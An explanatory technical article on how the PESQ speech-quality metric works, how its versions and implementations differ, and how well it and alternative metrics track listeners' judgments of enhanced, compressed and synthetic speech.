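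Next, a filter simulates the listener's equipment. The original version assumes a telephone handset, which, according to ITU (2007), strongly weakens everything below 300 Hz and above 3,100 Hz. The wideband version assumes headphones and is mainly for audio between 50 and 7,000 Hz. Consonants such as "s" and "f" have much of their energy above 3,100 Hz, so a system that blurs them can lose points in the wideband version but hardly any in the original.

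The program then lines up the two recordings in time. Telephone networks delay speech, and the delay can change during an internet call. Someone who only hears the received signal doesn't notice a constant delay, so PESQ should not count it as damage. The program makes a rough estimate of the delay by comparing how the power of the two recordings changes over time, in steps of 4 milliseconds. It then divides the speech into utterances, refines the estimate for each one and tests whether the delay changed partway through. Without alignment, a shift of a tenth of a second could make PESQ compare a vowel in one recording with a consonant in the other.

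Alignment can still fail, so after calculating the differences between the recordings, the program tries a new alignment in passages where the differences are very large and keeps whichever alignment gives the smaller difference.

### From waveforms to loudness

The ear separates a sound into frequencies and follows how they change over short periods. To imitate this, the program cuts each recording into 32-millisecond frames, each overlapping the next by half. A Fourier transform gives the power in each frame at frequencies 31.25 Hz apart.

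These evenly spaced frequencies do not match human hearing. The ear analyses low frequencies in bands about 100 Hz wide, but its bands are about 700 Hz wide around 4,000 Hz. The Bark scale divides frequency to match these bands. The program groups the spectrum into 42 bands on this scale for recordings with 8,000 samples per second, and 49 for recordings with 16,000. Doubling the sampling rate doubles the range of frequencies but adds only seven bands, because the ear's bands are wider at high frequencies.

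Two corrections follow, for differences that bother listeners less than noise or distortion does.

- **Filtering.** A line or a microphone may make a whole recording duller or brighter. The program compares the average spectra of the two recordings during speech and adjusts the original to match the processed version, by up to 20 dB in each band.
- **Gain.** The volume may drift during a recording. The program compares the audible power of the two recordings frame by frame, smooths the result over time and adjusts the processed version to match the original.

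Both corrections are partial, so extreme filtering or sudden changes in volume still lower the score. However, slightly muffling every voice lowers the score less than expected from the size of the spectral change.

The program then converts power into loudness. Loudness grows much more slowly than power, and sounds below the threshold of hearing have no loudness at all. For a band with power P and a hearing threshold P₀, the loudness is

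L = S × (P₀/0.5)^γ × [(0.5 + 0.5 × P/P₀)^γ − 1]

where S is a constant that sets the units and γ is 0.23 for most bands. When P equals P₀, the square bracket is zero. Well above the threshold, L is roughly proportional to P^0.23, so doubling the loudness in a band takes about 20 times the power. This also makes the result depend on the assumed listening level. At a higher level, more of the faint noise in a recording rises above the threshold.

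### Masking and added sound

For every band and frame, the program subtracts the loudness of the original from the loudness of the processed version. It ignores small differences because a loud sound masks a faint change in the same band. The masking allowance is a quarter of the smaller of the two loudness values. To get the disturbance, the program sets any difference smaller than this allowance to zero and reduces any larger one by the allowance.

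Suppose a band has a loudness of 4 in the original and 6 in the processed version. The difference is 2 and the allowance is a quarter of 4, which is 1, so the disturbance is 2 - 1 = 1. If the loudness is instead 6 in the original and 4 in the processed version, the disturbance also has a size of 1.

Listeners do not react to these two cases in the same way. Added sound, such as a hiss or a whistle, tends to stand out as something separate from the voice. A missing part of the voice is harder to notice because nothing takes its place. PESQ therefore calculates a second, asymmetric disturbance, multiplying the first by

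[(P_processed + 50) / (P_original + 50)]^1.2

The program sets this factor to zero if it is below 3 and to 12 if it is above 12. When the sound's power is well above the constant of 50, the factor reaches 3 if the processed version has about 2.5 times the power of the original in that band. Smaller increases in power, and all decreases, add nothing to the asymmetric disturbance.

In the example, a rise in loudness from 4 to 6 means about 5.8 times the power, which gives a factor of 8.3. The added sound therefore produces a symmetric disturbance of 1 and an asymmetric disturbance of 8.3, while the equally large omission produces a symmetric disturbance of 1 and an asymmetric disturbance of 0. As a result, PESQ can penalize a speech enhancement system less for removing some of the voice along with the noise than for leaving in an equal amount of noise.

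### Averaging over frequency and time

Each frame now has a symmetric and an asymmetric disturbance for every band, and the program combines these into one value of each kind per frame. The asymmetric value is a weighted sum over the bands. For the symmetric value, the program raises the disturbances to a power before adding them, so one badly damaged band counts for more than slight damage spread over many. Quiet frames get slightly more weight than loud ones, and an upper limit prevents a single frame from dominating the result.

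The program combines frames in two stages. It first groups them into overlapping windows of 20 frames, about a third of a second, or roughly the length of a syllable or two. For each window, it averages the sixth powers of the frame disturbances and takes the sixth root. If one frame has a disturbance of 10 and the other 19 have none, the result is 6.1, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. A short click can therefore greatly raise the disturbance for the whole window, much as it would spoil the syllable for a listener.

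The program squares the window values, averages them over the whole recording and takes the square root. This still gives extra weight to the worst passages, but far less. It produces two numbers for the recording, a symmetric disturbance d_sym and an asymmetric disturbance d_asym.

### The raw score and the listener scale

The raw score subtracts both disturbances from 4.5:

raw = 4.5 − 0.1 × d_sym − 0.0309 × d_asym

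Two identical recordings have no disturbance and score 4.5. According to ITU (2003), raw scores lie between −0.5 and 4.5, which does not match the listeners' scale of 1 to 5. A further recommendation, P.862.1, therefore added a curve that converts the raw score into an estimate of the mean opinion score, called MOS-LQO (listening quality objective). The curve came from a large collection of listener ratings in different languages and applications:

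narrowband MOS-LQO = 0.999 + 4 / (1 + exp(−1.4945 × raw + 4.6607))

The wideband version, P.862.2, has a curve of the same form with different constants:

wideband MOS-LQO = 0.999 + 4 / (1 + exp(−1.3669 × raw + 3.8224))

In narrowband PESQ, a recording with d_sym = 10 and d_asym = 20 has a raw score of 4.5 − 1.0 − 0.618 = 2.882. The exponent in the MOS-LQO formula is then −1.4945 × 2.882 + 4.6607 = 0.354, so the MOS-LQO is 0.999 + 4/(1 + 1.424) = 2.65.

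Putting the same 2.88 into the wideband formula gives 3.12, but that is not the recording's wideband score. The wideband filter lets through frequencies that the telephone filter removes, so the program would calculate different disturbances and a different raw value. You can't convert a narrowband score into a wideband one without the recordings.

| Raw value | Narrowband MOS-LQO | Wideband MOS-LQO |
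|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| 2.0 | 1.63 | 2.01 |
| 3.0 | 2.82 | 3.28 |
| 4.0 | 4.15 | 4.35 |
| 4.5 | 4.55 | 4.64 |

The curves are steep in the middle and flat at the ends. In the narrowband version, raising the raw score from 1 to 2 adds 0.47 to the MOS-LQO, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds 1.19. The same reduction in disturbance therefore raises the MOS-LQO more for recordings of middling quality than for very bad ones.

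Within the narrowband version, the curve preserves the order of two recordings but can change the order of two systems' averages. Suppose one system has raw scores of 2.0 and 4.0 on two recordings, and another scores 3.02 on both. The second system has the higher raw average, 3.02 against 3.00. After conversion, the first system leads by 2.89 to 2.85. For the same reason, readers cannot convert a paper's average raw score with the formula and need the raw score of every recording instead.

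A user can quickly check which version of PESQ a program calculates by comparing a clean recording with itself. This should return the highest possible score: 4.50 for raw PESQ, 4.55 for narrowband MOS-LQO or 4.64 for wideband. In published results, barring errors, a score below 1 must be raw and a score above 4.55 must be wideband.

### Four versions under one name

The table shows one noisy recording's score under each version. The three MOS-LQO values come from the documentation of audiolabs' *pesqc2*, a free Python package that Torcoli and colleagues released with their study. Applying the inverse of the P.862.1 formula to the narrowband value gives the raw score.

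| Version | Standard | Score of the same recording |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowband, raw | P.862 | 1.97 |
| Narrowband, MOS-LQO | P.862.1 | 1.61 |
| Wideband, MOS-LQO | P.862.2 | 1.08 |
| Wideband, MOS-LQO, corrected | P.862.2 with Corrigendum 2 | 1.51 |

The lowest and highest scores differ by 0.89, although all four come from the same two files. Judging by its name, the test file contains speech and babble at equal levels, a harsher condition than most benchmarks use.

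Torcoli and colleagues compared the versions on a larger scale using ODAQ, a public collection of stereo recordings with many kinds of processing and levels of quality. They mixed the recordings down to mono and downsampled them to 16 kHz. They then calculated the root mean squared difference, a kind of average that gives large differences extra weight, between each version and uncorrected wideband PESQ. It was 0.58 for raw narrowband scores, 0.57 for narrowband MOS-LQO, and 0.52 for corrected wideband PESQ. The largest difference on a single recording was 1.86 for raw narrowband scores and 1.30 for corrected wideband PESQ.

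These figures come from that collection, which also includes items without speech. The differences could be smaller or larger on an ordinary speech enhancement test, but the noisy recording in the table suggests they will not be negligible.

### What Corrigendum 2 corrects

The correction fixes an error that remained in the wideband version for more than a decade. ITU (2018) explains that the program passed the audio to its loudness model at the wrong level. This exaggerated the damage in recordings, and wideband scores averaged 0.8 points below listeners' ratings.

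The fix is to multiply three coefficients of the wideband filter by 0.251188, which lowers the level by 12 dB. The filter removes sound below about 100 Hz and should leave the rest nearly unchanged. Judging by the coefficients, the old filter amplified the rest by 9 dB, while the corrected one reduces it by 3 dB. If speech enters at PESQ's standard 79 dB, it therefore reached the loudness model at 88 dB with the old filter, instead of the 76 dB that the corrigendum specifies.

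An excess of 12 dB is about 16 times the power. Since loudness is roughly proportional to power raised to the 0.23, every clearly audible sound became about 1.9 times as loud in the model. The differences between the two recordings grew by about the same factor, and noise that listeners could not have heard rose above the hearing threshold.

Adding 0.8 to old scores would not correct them, because the change varies between recordings. A perfect recording has no disturbance at any level, so it scores 4.64 with or without the correction. The score of the noisy recording in the table rose by 0.43. In Torcoli and colleagues' data, the average change was at most 0.52, because an average never exceeds the root mean square. ITU's 0.8 measures the distance from listeners' ratings, so it need not equal the change in the score.

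On two listening tests, Torcoli and colleagues found that the scores had similar correlations with listeners' ratings with and without the correction. A laboratory that compares its own systems on the uncorrected version will therefore usually rank them much as it would on the corrected one. But it will be misled if it compares those scores with corrected ones from elsewhere, or reads them as the ratings listeners would give.

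The correction also has two names. ITU (2017) approved it in October 2017 as Corrigendum 1 to P.862.2 but put its publication on hold, and the same text became Corrigendum 2 to P.862 in March 2018. Citations to either one refer to the same change to the code.

### Which software computes which version

The ITU described the correction in text but left users to change the reference program themselves, and most did not. Torcoli and colleagues found that none of the free implementations included the correction, so they produced one that does.

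| Software | Narrowband, raw | Narrowband, MOS-LQO | Wideband, uncorrected | Wideband, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU reference program (C) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| ludlows/PESQ (Python) | no | yes | yes | no |
| torch-pesq (PyTorch) | no | no | approximately | no |
| python-pesq, also called pypesq (Python) | yes | no | no | no |
| Loizou's program (MATLAB) | yes | no | no | no |
| audiolabs/PESQ (Python) | no | yes | no | yes |

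Two Python packages for computing PESQ have easily confused names but return different scores. The package *pesq*, from ludlows/PESQ, returns a MOS-LQO, while *pypesq* returns a raw narrowband score. Someone who uses the wrong one will get a plausible score without any warning.

The corrected package, *pesqc2*, is a modified copy of ludlows/PESQ, and its function is also called "pesq". Switching to *pesqc2* can take a single changed line, after which every wideband score goes up and the narrowband scores stay the same. The noisy recording supplied with *pesqc2* is a good test, because it should score 1.083 without the correction and 1.513 with it.

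A package's release date does not show which version of PESQ it implements. piwheels' *pesq* (2019), an index page for the ludlows package, lists the first release in December 2019 and the latest in May 2022. Both came out after the corrigendum, but the package wraps ITU's reference code, which never received the corrigendum's change. "We used the latest version of PESQ" could mean the latest text of the standard or the latest release of a package that does not follow that text.

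Programs that implement the same version of PESQ agree much better than different versions do. The root mean squared difference from the ITU program was 0.03 for ludlows/PESQ and 0.14 for torch-pesq, though torch-pesq differed much more on some recordings.

The larger error comes from simplifications in torch-pesq, which is designed for training neural networks and so must let a program trace how a small change in the audio changes the score. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026) explains that torch-pesq leaves out time alignment and uses a simpler method to match the levels. A processed recording that lags behind its original by a few hundredths of a second could therefore score far worse than in the ITU program. For final results, researchers should use one of the other wideband programs.

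### How the gaps compare with published gains

New enhancement systems often improve on earlier ones by a few hundredths or tenths of a PESQ point. De Oliveira and colleagues trained SEMamba with and without an extra PESQ-based objective and tested both versions on VoiceBank-DEMAND, a widely used test set of noisy speech with clean originals. The average PESQ score was 3.35 without the objective and 3.42 with it. In another system, SB-SGMSE+, doubling the weight of a PESQ objective raised the average from 3.56 to 3.73.

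| What changes | Difference in PESQ |
|---|---|
| ludlows/PESQ instead of the ITU program | 0.03 |
| SEMamba with the PESQ objective instead of without | 0.07 |
| torch-pesq instead of the ITU program | 0.14 |
| SB-SGMSE+ with twice the weight on PESQ | 0.17 |
| Corrected wideband instead of uncorrected | 0.52, at most 1.30 |
| Narrowband MOS-LQO instead of uncorrected wideband | 0.57 |
| Raw narrowband instead of uncorrected wideband | 0.58, at most 1.86 |

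The gains are differences between averages over 824 recordings, while the gaps between versions and programs are typical differences on single recordings from another collection. Averaging would largely cancel out random differences but not the effect of the correction, which systematically raises scores for damaged speech. A system scored with the corrected version could appear to beat a rival scored with the uncorrected one by several times SEMamba's gain without being better.

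Comparisons within one paper are safe if its authors computed all the PESQ scores themselves with the same program. Tables that copy scores for older systems from the original papers may rank the systems wrongly, even if each score is correct.

Readers can detect a difference in PESQ versions if papers report the score of the untreated noisy recordings. De Oliveira and colleagues link to ludlows/PESQ and report 1.97 for the noisy recordings in VoiceBank-DEMAND. This score does not depend on any enhancement system, so every paper that uses the same test set and PESQ version should report nearly the same value. If a paper reports a clearly different one, its authors used another version, another program or altered recordings, and its results are not comparable with those in a table where the noisy score is 1.97.

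Most published wideband scores are uncorrected, according to Torcoli and colleagues. Researchers therefore have good reason to keep reporting the uncorrected score when comparing a system with earlier work, despite its known error. Adding the corrected score in a separate column takes little effort and gives readers an estimate closer to the listeners' scale.

### Recordings that PESQ can score

Narrowband PESQ accepts 8,000 or 16,000 samples per second, and wideband PESQ accepts only 16,000. A closing note in the *pesqc2* documentation limits narrowband scores to 8,000 samples per second, but the example above it contradicts this by scoring one recording in both modes. Torcoli and colleagues list both rates for narrowband.

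Many current systems produce 44,100 or 48,000 samples per second, so researchers have to convert their output to a lower rate before computing PESQ. At 16,000 samples per second, a recording cannot contain anything above 8,000 Hz, so the score cannot reflect a whistle at 10,000 Hz or a system's success in restoring the upper range of a voice. PESQ's successor, POLQA, covers the full audible range. Papers should name the software that converted the recordings, as Torcoli and colleagues do, because a poor conversion can add distortion.

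PESQ scores are also less reliable for short clips. The program has little speech from which to estimate the delay and the average spectrum, and one odd syllable can determine much of the score. ITU's application guide for PESQ, P.862.3, has separate sections on the length of the recording, the amount of active speech (time when someone is talking) and the silence at either end. The usual working rule is at least 3.2 seconds of active speech, with about half a second of silence before and after.

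The most popular test set, VoiceBank-DEMAND, does not fit this rule well. De Oliveira and colleagues could calculate POLQA for only 56% of its recordings, because the rest did not meet POLQA's minimum length of speech. They still report PESQ for the test set, so getting a score does not show that a recording was suitable. On EARS-WHAM, a newer test set with longer recordings, they could calculate POLQA for 98%.

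PESQ is also meant for single-channel audio. Most programs reject stereo files, but the ITU program accepts them, and Torcoli and colleagues could not tell whether this was intentional. The ITU program reads the left and right samples alternately, as one long recording. If the two channels are identical, every sample appears twice in a row, so the program in effect analyses speech at half speed and an octave too low. The resulting scores look plausible, and in two listening tests they followed people's ratings only slightly less well than scores from more sensible methods.

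One of those methods averages the two channels before calculating PESQ. Another calculates PESQ for each channel and averages the scores. The tests did not show which is better. Averaging the channels can hide damage that has opposite signs in the left and right, because it cancels out. Separate scores are therefore safer for systems that process each channel independently. The paper should state which method it used.

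The Python function takes the original recording first and the processed recording second, and it is easy to swap them by mistake. If a user does, noise that a system failed to remove counts as sound missing from the processed recording, and missing sound adds little to the asymmetric disturbance.

The other mistake is to include failed recordings in the average. If the program finds no speech or the file is too short, it stops with an error by default, but users can set it to return a score of −1 and continue. Ten such scores among 824 recordings that would otherwise have scored about 3 lower the average by 0.05, which is most of SEMamba's gain. Researchers should leave failed recordings out for every system in the comparison and report how many there were.

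### A withdrawn standard

PESQ is no longer an ITU standard. On its page for P.862, ITU-T describes the whole family, from P.862 to P.862.3, as out of date and "deleted on 5 January 2024". It refers users to P.863, the POLQA standard, and its accompanying documents.

Papers give other dates for when PESQ was replaced or withdrawn. De Oliveira and colleagues write that POLQA superseded PESQ in 2011, the year the ITU standardised POLQA. But PESQ remained in force, and the ITU was still approving corrections to it in 2017 and 2018. Torcoli and colleagues date the withdrawal to 2018, the year of the last corrigendum. The ITU's own date for the withdrawal, January 2024, is the one to cite.

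The programs return the same scores as they did before the deletion. But users should not expect the ITU to settle the remaining confusion, for example by releasing a reference program with the correction built in, so authors have to say which PESQ they mean. For VoiceBank-DEMAND, one sentence is enough: "We calculated wideband PESQ (P.862.2 without Corrigendum 2) with the Python package *pesq* 0.0.4 on single-channel recordings at 16 kHz and averaged the scores over all 824 files, with no failures; the untreated noisy recordings score 1.97."

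## Checking PESQ on enhanced, compressed and synthetic speech

PESQ needs a recording of what the output should have sounded like, and many speech tasks have no such recording.

| Task | Is there a valid original? |
|---|---|
| Removing noise that researchers added to clean speech | Yes, the clean speech |
| Compressing speech with a codec | Yes, the input |
| Rebuilding missing frequencies or badly damaged passages | Only in part, because several results can be equally plausible |
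| Text-to-speech | Usually not, because there are many good ways to read a sentence |
| Voice conversion (giving a recording another person's voice) | Usually not, because that person rarely recorded the same sentence with the same timing |

When a telephone line removes everything above 4,000 Hz, the rest of the recording limits what a missing "s" could have sounded like but does not determine it. A system that restores the missing frequencies may therefore produce a natural "s" that differs from the speaker's. This difference lowers the wideband PESQ score but barely affects the narrowband score.

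For text-to-speech, researchers sometimes have a human reading of the same sentence to compare against, but PESQ would give even an excellent synthetic reading a bad score. PESQ can correct a delay, but it cannot stretch or shorten a sound. If the synthesiser holds one vowel a tenth of a second longer, everything after it lags by about six frames, and PESQ compares vowels with consonants until its next correction. Intonation causes a similar problem. A voice at 120 Hz has overtones at 240 and 360 Hz, while one at 150 Hz has them at 300 and 450 Hz. PESQ treats the difference as sound missing from some bands and added to others, although both readings may be equally natural.

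A wrong word can lower a PESQ score less than a faint hiss does. As an invented example, take a ten-second recording in which every frame has a disturbance of 1, except for a wrong consonant that lasts six frames and has a disturbance of 10. The consonant falls in about two of the recording's 62 windows, so the symmetric disturbance rises from 1.0 to about 1.8 and the raw score drops by 0.08. A faint hiss that raised every frame's disturbance from 1 to 2 would lower the raw score by 0.10, even if everyone still understood every word.

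### PESQ and listeners' ratings

For tasks with a valid original, PESQ often agrees well with listeners. Torcoli and colleagues compared PESQ with ratings from two listening tests of systems that make speech stand out from other sounds in stereo recordings, for example film-like music and effects. The correlation (r) was between 0.73 and 0.85, depending on the test, the PESQ version and the treatment of the two channels. Kendall's τ, converted to be comparable with r, was between 0.66 and 0.90. The systems in one of the tests differed widely in quality, which makes agreement easier.

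In another listening test, the correlation between PESQ and listeners' ratings was only 0.28. That test included a generative system optimised on PESQ, and Torcoli and colleagues conclude that its higher PESQ scores did not reflect better sound.

Two studies from late 2025 tested PESQ on neural codecs, which compress speech to few bits and rebuild the waveform with a neural network. *Evaluating Objective Speech Quality Metrics for Neural Audio Codecs* (Lanzendörfer and Grötschla, 2025) ranked PESQ second of 19 metrics on clean speech and first on speech with background sound. *Assessing Speech Quality Metrics for Evaluation of Neural Audio Codecs* (Mack, Topaloglu and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 metrics. PESQ tied with WARP-Q as the best classical method, but every metric with a correlation above 0.8 was a neural network.

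Both studies used a form of MUSHRA, a test in which listeners rate recordings from 0 to 100 and can compare them with the original. SCOREQ, a neural network trained on listeners' ratings, was the best metric on clean speech in both studies. The table lists its reference-based version.

| | Lanzendörfer and Grötschla | Mack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PESQ's correlation (r) | 0.89 for speech, 0.90 with background sound | 0.73 |
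| SCOREQ's correlation (r) | 0.94 for speech, 0.87 with background sound | 0.87 |
| Codecs | 6 models, 2.6 to 7.7 kbps | 17 conditions, 0.9 to 8 kbps |
| Recordings | 11 of speech, 11 with background sound | 100 of clean speech |
| Sampling rate of the original | 48 kHz | 24 kHz |
| Listening test | All versions side by side, 11 or 17 listeners | One version at a time, about 7 ratings each |

The difference in content explains little of the gap, because PESQ did about as well with background sound as without it. Less precise ratings could explain part of it, since averaging seven ratings removes less noise than averaging eleven. But noisy ratings lower every metric's correlation by about the same proportion. SCOREQ fell from 0.94 to 0.87 on clean speech, and the same proportional fall would have taken PESQ from 0.89 to about 0.82. PESQ fell to 0.73, so something must have affected it in particular.

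Low bitrates are the most likely cause. Ten of the 17 conditions in Mack and colleagues' study used 1.5 kbps or less. At 1 kbps, a codec has 1,000 bits to describe each second of speech, compared with 256,000 in an ordinary uncompressed recording at 16 kHz. The decoder has to make up much of the detail, and PESQ lowers the score when that detail differs from the original, even if it sounds plausible. Codecs whose listener ratings differed by up to 35 points got almost the same PESQ score. This explanation is unproven, though, because Mack and colleagues give no separate correlation for the lowest bitrates.

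The same problem appears with ViSQOL, a related metric that also compares the output with the original. In *An Ultra-Low-Bitrate Neural Speech Codec with Plain-to-Pseudo Synergistic Vector Quantization*, Jiang, Ai and colleagues (2026) compared their codec with an older one, MDCTCodec, at 0.5 kbps. The older codec scored higher on ViSQOL, 3.63 to 3.48, but listeners clearly preferred the new one. Jiang and colleagues did not report PESQ, but they argue that it puts generative codecs at the same disadvantage.

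Sampling rate may also have put PESQ at a disadvantage. Eight of the 17 conditions used codecs that run at 16 kHz and therefore lose everything above 8,000 Hz. Listeners compared them with an original that could contain sound up to 12,000 Hz, so they could hear the loss. For the reference-based metrics, however, Mack and colleagues converted the original to each codec's rate, which removed the frequencies the codec had lost. The codecs in the other study could all reproduce sound up to at least 12,000 Hz.

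Among the best codecs, PESQ scores still rose with the listeners' ratings, while several reference-free learned MOS predictors gave all of these codecs nearly the same score. Mack and colleagues suggest that the predictors' training data caused this, because many listeners give any very good recording a 5. PESQ is therefore a reasonable choice for comparing good codecs at several kilobits per second, but a poor one near 1 kbps.

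### Generative and conventional enhancement

A conventional enhancement system learns to turn a noisy recording into a single best estimate of the clean one, while a generative system learns what clean speech sounds like and produces speech that fits the noisy recording. If noise has drowned out a quiet consonant, a conventional system may remove the consonant along with the noise, whereas a generative system may replace it with a clear consonant that could be the wrong one.

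A generative system can score higher on PESQ than a discriminative one. In *Analysing Diffusion-based Generative Approaches versus Discriminative Approaches for Speech Restoration*, Lemercier, Richter and colleagues (2022) trained nearly the same network with each approach. The generative version scored higher on PESQ for removing both noise (2.94 against 2.67) and echo (2.64 against 2.19). They did not run a listening test, and they warned that such metrics may agree poorly with listeners, especially when the task is to rebuild missing frequencies.

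The URGENT contests do include listening tests. The table shows three systems from 2025, as reported in *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Saijo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Character accuracy is the share of characters that a speech recogniser gets right. Speaker similarity compares the voice with the original speaker's, and higher is better.

| System | PESQ | POLQA | Character accuracy | Speaker similarity | MOS (English only) |
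|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy recordings | 1.31 | 1.83 | 73.4% | 0.55 | 2.13 |
| T1, conventional | 2.64 | 3.40 | 79.8% | 0.76 | 3.24 |
| T3, hybrid | 2.45 | 3.16 | 77.1% | 0.71 | 3.44 |
| T13, generative | 1.34 | 1.99 | 67.9% | 0.47 | 3.69 |

Listeners ranked these three systems in the opposite order to PESQ. But T13, the generative system that often invented speech, made words harder to recognise than in the noisy recordings and voices less like the original speakers'. It did much worse in some languages than in others. Sach and colleagues found that the similarity between its speech sounds and the originals was 0.71 in English but 0.44 in Japanese, which was missing from the training data.

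T13 is an extreme case, but PESQ also predicted listeners' ratings of the other systems poorly. Over the thirteen systems that Sach and colleagues list, the correlation between PESQ and MOS works out at −0.21, or 0.22 without T13. Twelve systems are too few for a precise figure, and PESQ covers only the recordings that have a clean original, while listeners also rated real noisy recordings. Still, both figures are far below the rank correlation of 0.77 from the 2024 contest, where quality varied more widely.

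In all four languages, listeners rated the hybrid and generative systems as a group higher than the conventional ones, with an average MOS of 3.14 against 2.98. The best-rated system overall was a hybrid with a PESQ of 2.41, lower than the top conventional system's 2.61.

Very low PESQ scores were also a sign of lost words in 2024. Two teams in Zhang and colleagues' results scored 1.36 and 1.47 on PESQ, slightly above the noisy recordings' 1.26. Listeners gave them 3.05 and 3.17, far above the noisy recordings' 1.88. But a speech recogniser got only 41% and 32% of their words right, compared with 62% for the noisy recordings. DNSMOS, a learned MOS predictor, ranked the first of these teams highest of all entries.

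*ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that hybrid systems consistently beat the purely generative and purely conventional baselines on both reference-based and reference-free metrics. Six systems advanced to the listening test, but Li and colleagues have not yet published a detailed analysis.

*Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality* (Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues, 2026) gives PESQ scores for the finalists on the contest's public test set. The system from team baird, which won the listening test, scored 2.72, lower than the 2.81 of a rival called WR. The gap is small, and the listening test used different recordings. Listeners also do not always agree about such close systems. In a small test by Ochiai and colleagues, with ten recordings and eleven listeners, the system that had come last in the contest's listening test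 beat baird's by 8.5 points out of 100.

### Enhancement that makes speech harder to understand

A system can raise PESQ while making words harder to recognise. In *DriftSE*, Xu, Caviedes-Nozal and colleagues (2026) trained a generative system to match clean speech in the feature space of another neural network. One version used a network trained to recognise everyday sounds, such as alarms or traffic, rather than speech in particular. On VoiceBank-DEMAND, this version raised PESQ from 1.99 to 2.49, but the share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong also rose, from 9.4% to 11.4%. Versions that used networks trained on speech lowered that share to about 8%.

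de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, tested how well people understand enhanced speech. Twenty participants typed out what they heard in noisy recordings and in the output of five enhancement systems, and could replay each recording. The table compares their accuracy with that of two speech recognisers, Whisper (the Large v3 Turbo version) and QuartzNet, and with three automatic metrics.

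| Recording | Words right, people | Words right, Whisper | Words right, QuartzNet | ESTOI | POLQA | SCOREQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 85.6% | 94.1% | 58.2% | 0.56 | 1.86 | 1.91 |
| NCSN++M, conventional | 81.2% | 91.4% | 71.2% | 0.73 | 2.38 | 2.80 |
| SE-Mamba, conventional | 77.7% | 86.7% | 72.7% | 0.72 | 2.79 | 3.07 |
| StoRM, hybrid | 76.7% | 85.8% | 66.2% | 0.73 | 2.55 | 3.17 |
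| SB-SGMSE+, hybrid | 76.1% | 84.7% | 62.3% | 0.74 | 2.37 | 3.04 |
| SGMSE+, generative | 69.0% | 77.9% | 59.7% | 0.71 | 2.41 | 3.46 |

Every system made the noisy recordings harder for people to understand, and the one with the highest predicted quality (SCOREQ) made them the hardest to understand. The test was difficult because the systems were trained on VoiceBank-DEMAND, while the test recordings came from another collection and had fairly strong noise. Each listener score is based on only 60 transcriptions, so small differences between systems mean little, but the drop from 85.6% to 69.0% is large.

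### What the alternatives measure

POLQA, PESQ's full-range successor, works on the same principle and scores speech from 1 to 5. It also needs a valid original, and it gave T13 almost as low a score as PESQ did. In the transcription test, POLQA rated SE-Mamba highest, although people understood NCSN++M better. de Oliveira and colleagues point out that SE-Mamba's training included a PESQ objective, which may have raised its POLQA score because the two metrics are so similar. Access to POLQA is also an obstacle, and it forced Lanzendörfer and Grötschla to leave the metric out of their study.

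SI-SDR compares the waveforms directly, without a model of hearing. If s is the original and ŝ the processed recording, it first finds the scaling factor α that brings the original closest to the output, and then compares the power of the scaled original with the power of the remaining error:

α = (ŝ · s) / ‖s‖²

SI-SDR = 10 log₁₀ ( ‖αs‖² / ‖αs − ŝ‖² )

SI-SDR is 20 dB when the error has a hundredth of the power of the scaled original. The metric is easy to calculate and interpret, and it shows how much of the original waveform survives, but it penalises differences nobody can hear. If a system delays a pure 1,000 Hz tone by a quarter of a millisecond, SI-SDR falls to minus infinity, although the tone sounds the same.

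Compared with the noisy recordings, one of Xu and colleagues' systems for live use raised PESQ from 1.24 to 2.26 and nearly halved the word errors, but its SI-SDR fell from 5.4 to −33.8 dB. A small time shift could cause such a drop, and PESQ would correct the shift before comparing the recordings. Mack and colleagues found that measures like SI-SDR were among the weakest for neural codecs, which do not try to preserve the exact waveform.

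STOI and its extension ESTOI estimate how much of the speech a listener would understand. They split the original and output recordings into frequency bands and track how the strength of each band changes over time, since these patterns carry much of the information about speech sounds. The score is the average correlation between the original's patterns and the output's. In the transcription test, however, ESTOI rose from 0.56 for the noisy recordings to between 0.71 and 0.74 for the enhanced ones, even though people understood fewer words in the enhanced recordings. A high ESTOI therefore does not show that enhancement made the speech easier to understand.

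Word error rate (WER) checks the words themselves. A speech recogniser transcribes the output, and a program counts the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I) and divides by the number of words in the correct text (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If the sentence is "The train leaves platform two at nine" and the recogniser outputs "five" instead of "nine", the WER is 1/7, or 14%. Writing "a" instead of "the" would give the same WER, although it wouldn't change the departure time. WER also works for text-to-speech because it needs only the correct text, but it doesn't measure how the voice sounds.

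The result depends heavily on the recogniser. QuartzNet, an older and smaller model, transcribed every enhanced version better than the noisy recordings, while Whisper and people transcribed every enhanced version worse. Across the test conditions, QuartzNet's accuracy correlated with human accuracy at 0.74, compared with 0.97 for Whisper. A researcher who used QuartzNet would have concluded that enhancement made speech easier to understand. Xu and colleagues calculated their word error rates with QuartzNet, so the improvements they reported need to be confirmed with a recogniser whose accuracy is closer to that of human listeners.

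Strong recognisers, by contrast, use context to guess unclear words, so their scores can hide damage that makes listening difficult. Whisper got more words right than people did. It can also invent text, and in one case it repeated words so often that its accuracy was −2,061%. De Oliveira and colleagues therefore counted negative accuracies as zero in their averages. When they scored against a recogniser's transcript of the clean recording instead of the true text, accuracy rose by about two percentage points, because the recogniser tends to repeat its own mistakes.

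Phone similarity compares the individual speech sounds in the original and the output. A neural network transcribes the sounds in each, and the score falls with the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. This can reveal a changed consonant that a word recogniser would correct from context. But it requires an original, and the network may mistranscribe noisy speech that people understand. In the transcription test, phone similarity was 0.59 for the noisy recordings and 0.70 for the generative system, although people understood the noisy recordings far better.

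Learned MOS predictors need no original recording, so they also work for synthetic speech. In the 2024 contest, UTMOS and SCOREQ agreed with listeners' ratings better than any other automatic metric. Some predictors are less accurate on material unlike their training data. In Lanzendörfer and Grötschla's study, DNSMOS scores had a correlation of 0.68 with listeners' ratings on clean speech but −0.07 when there was background sound.

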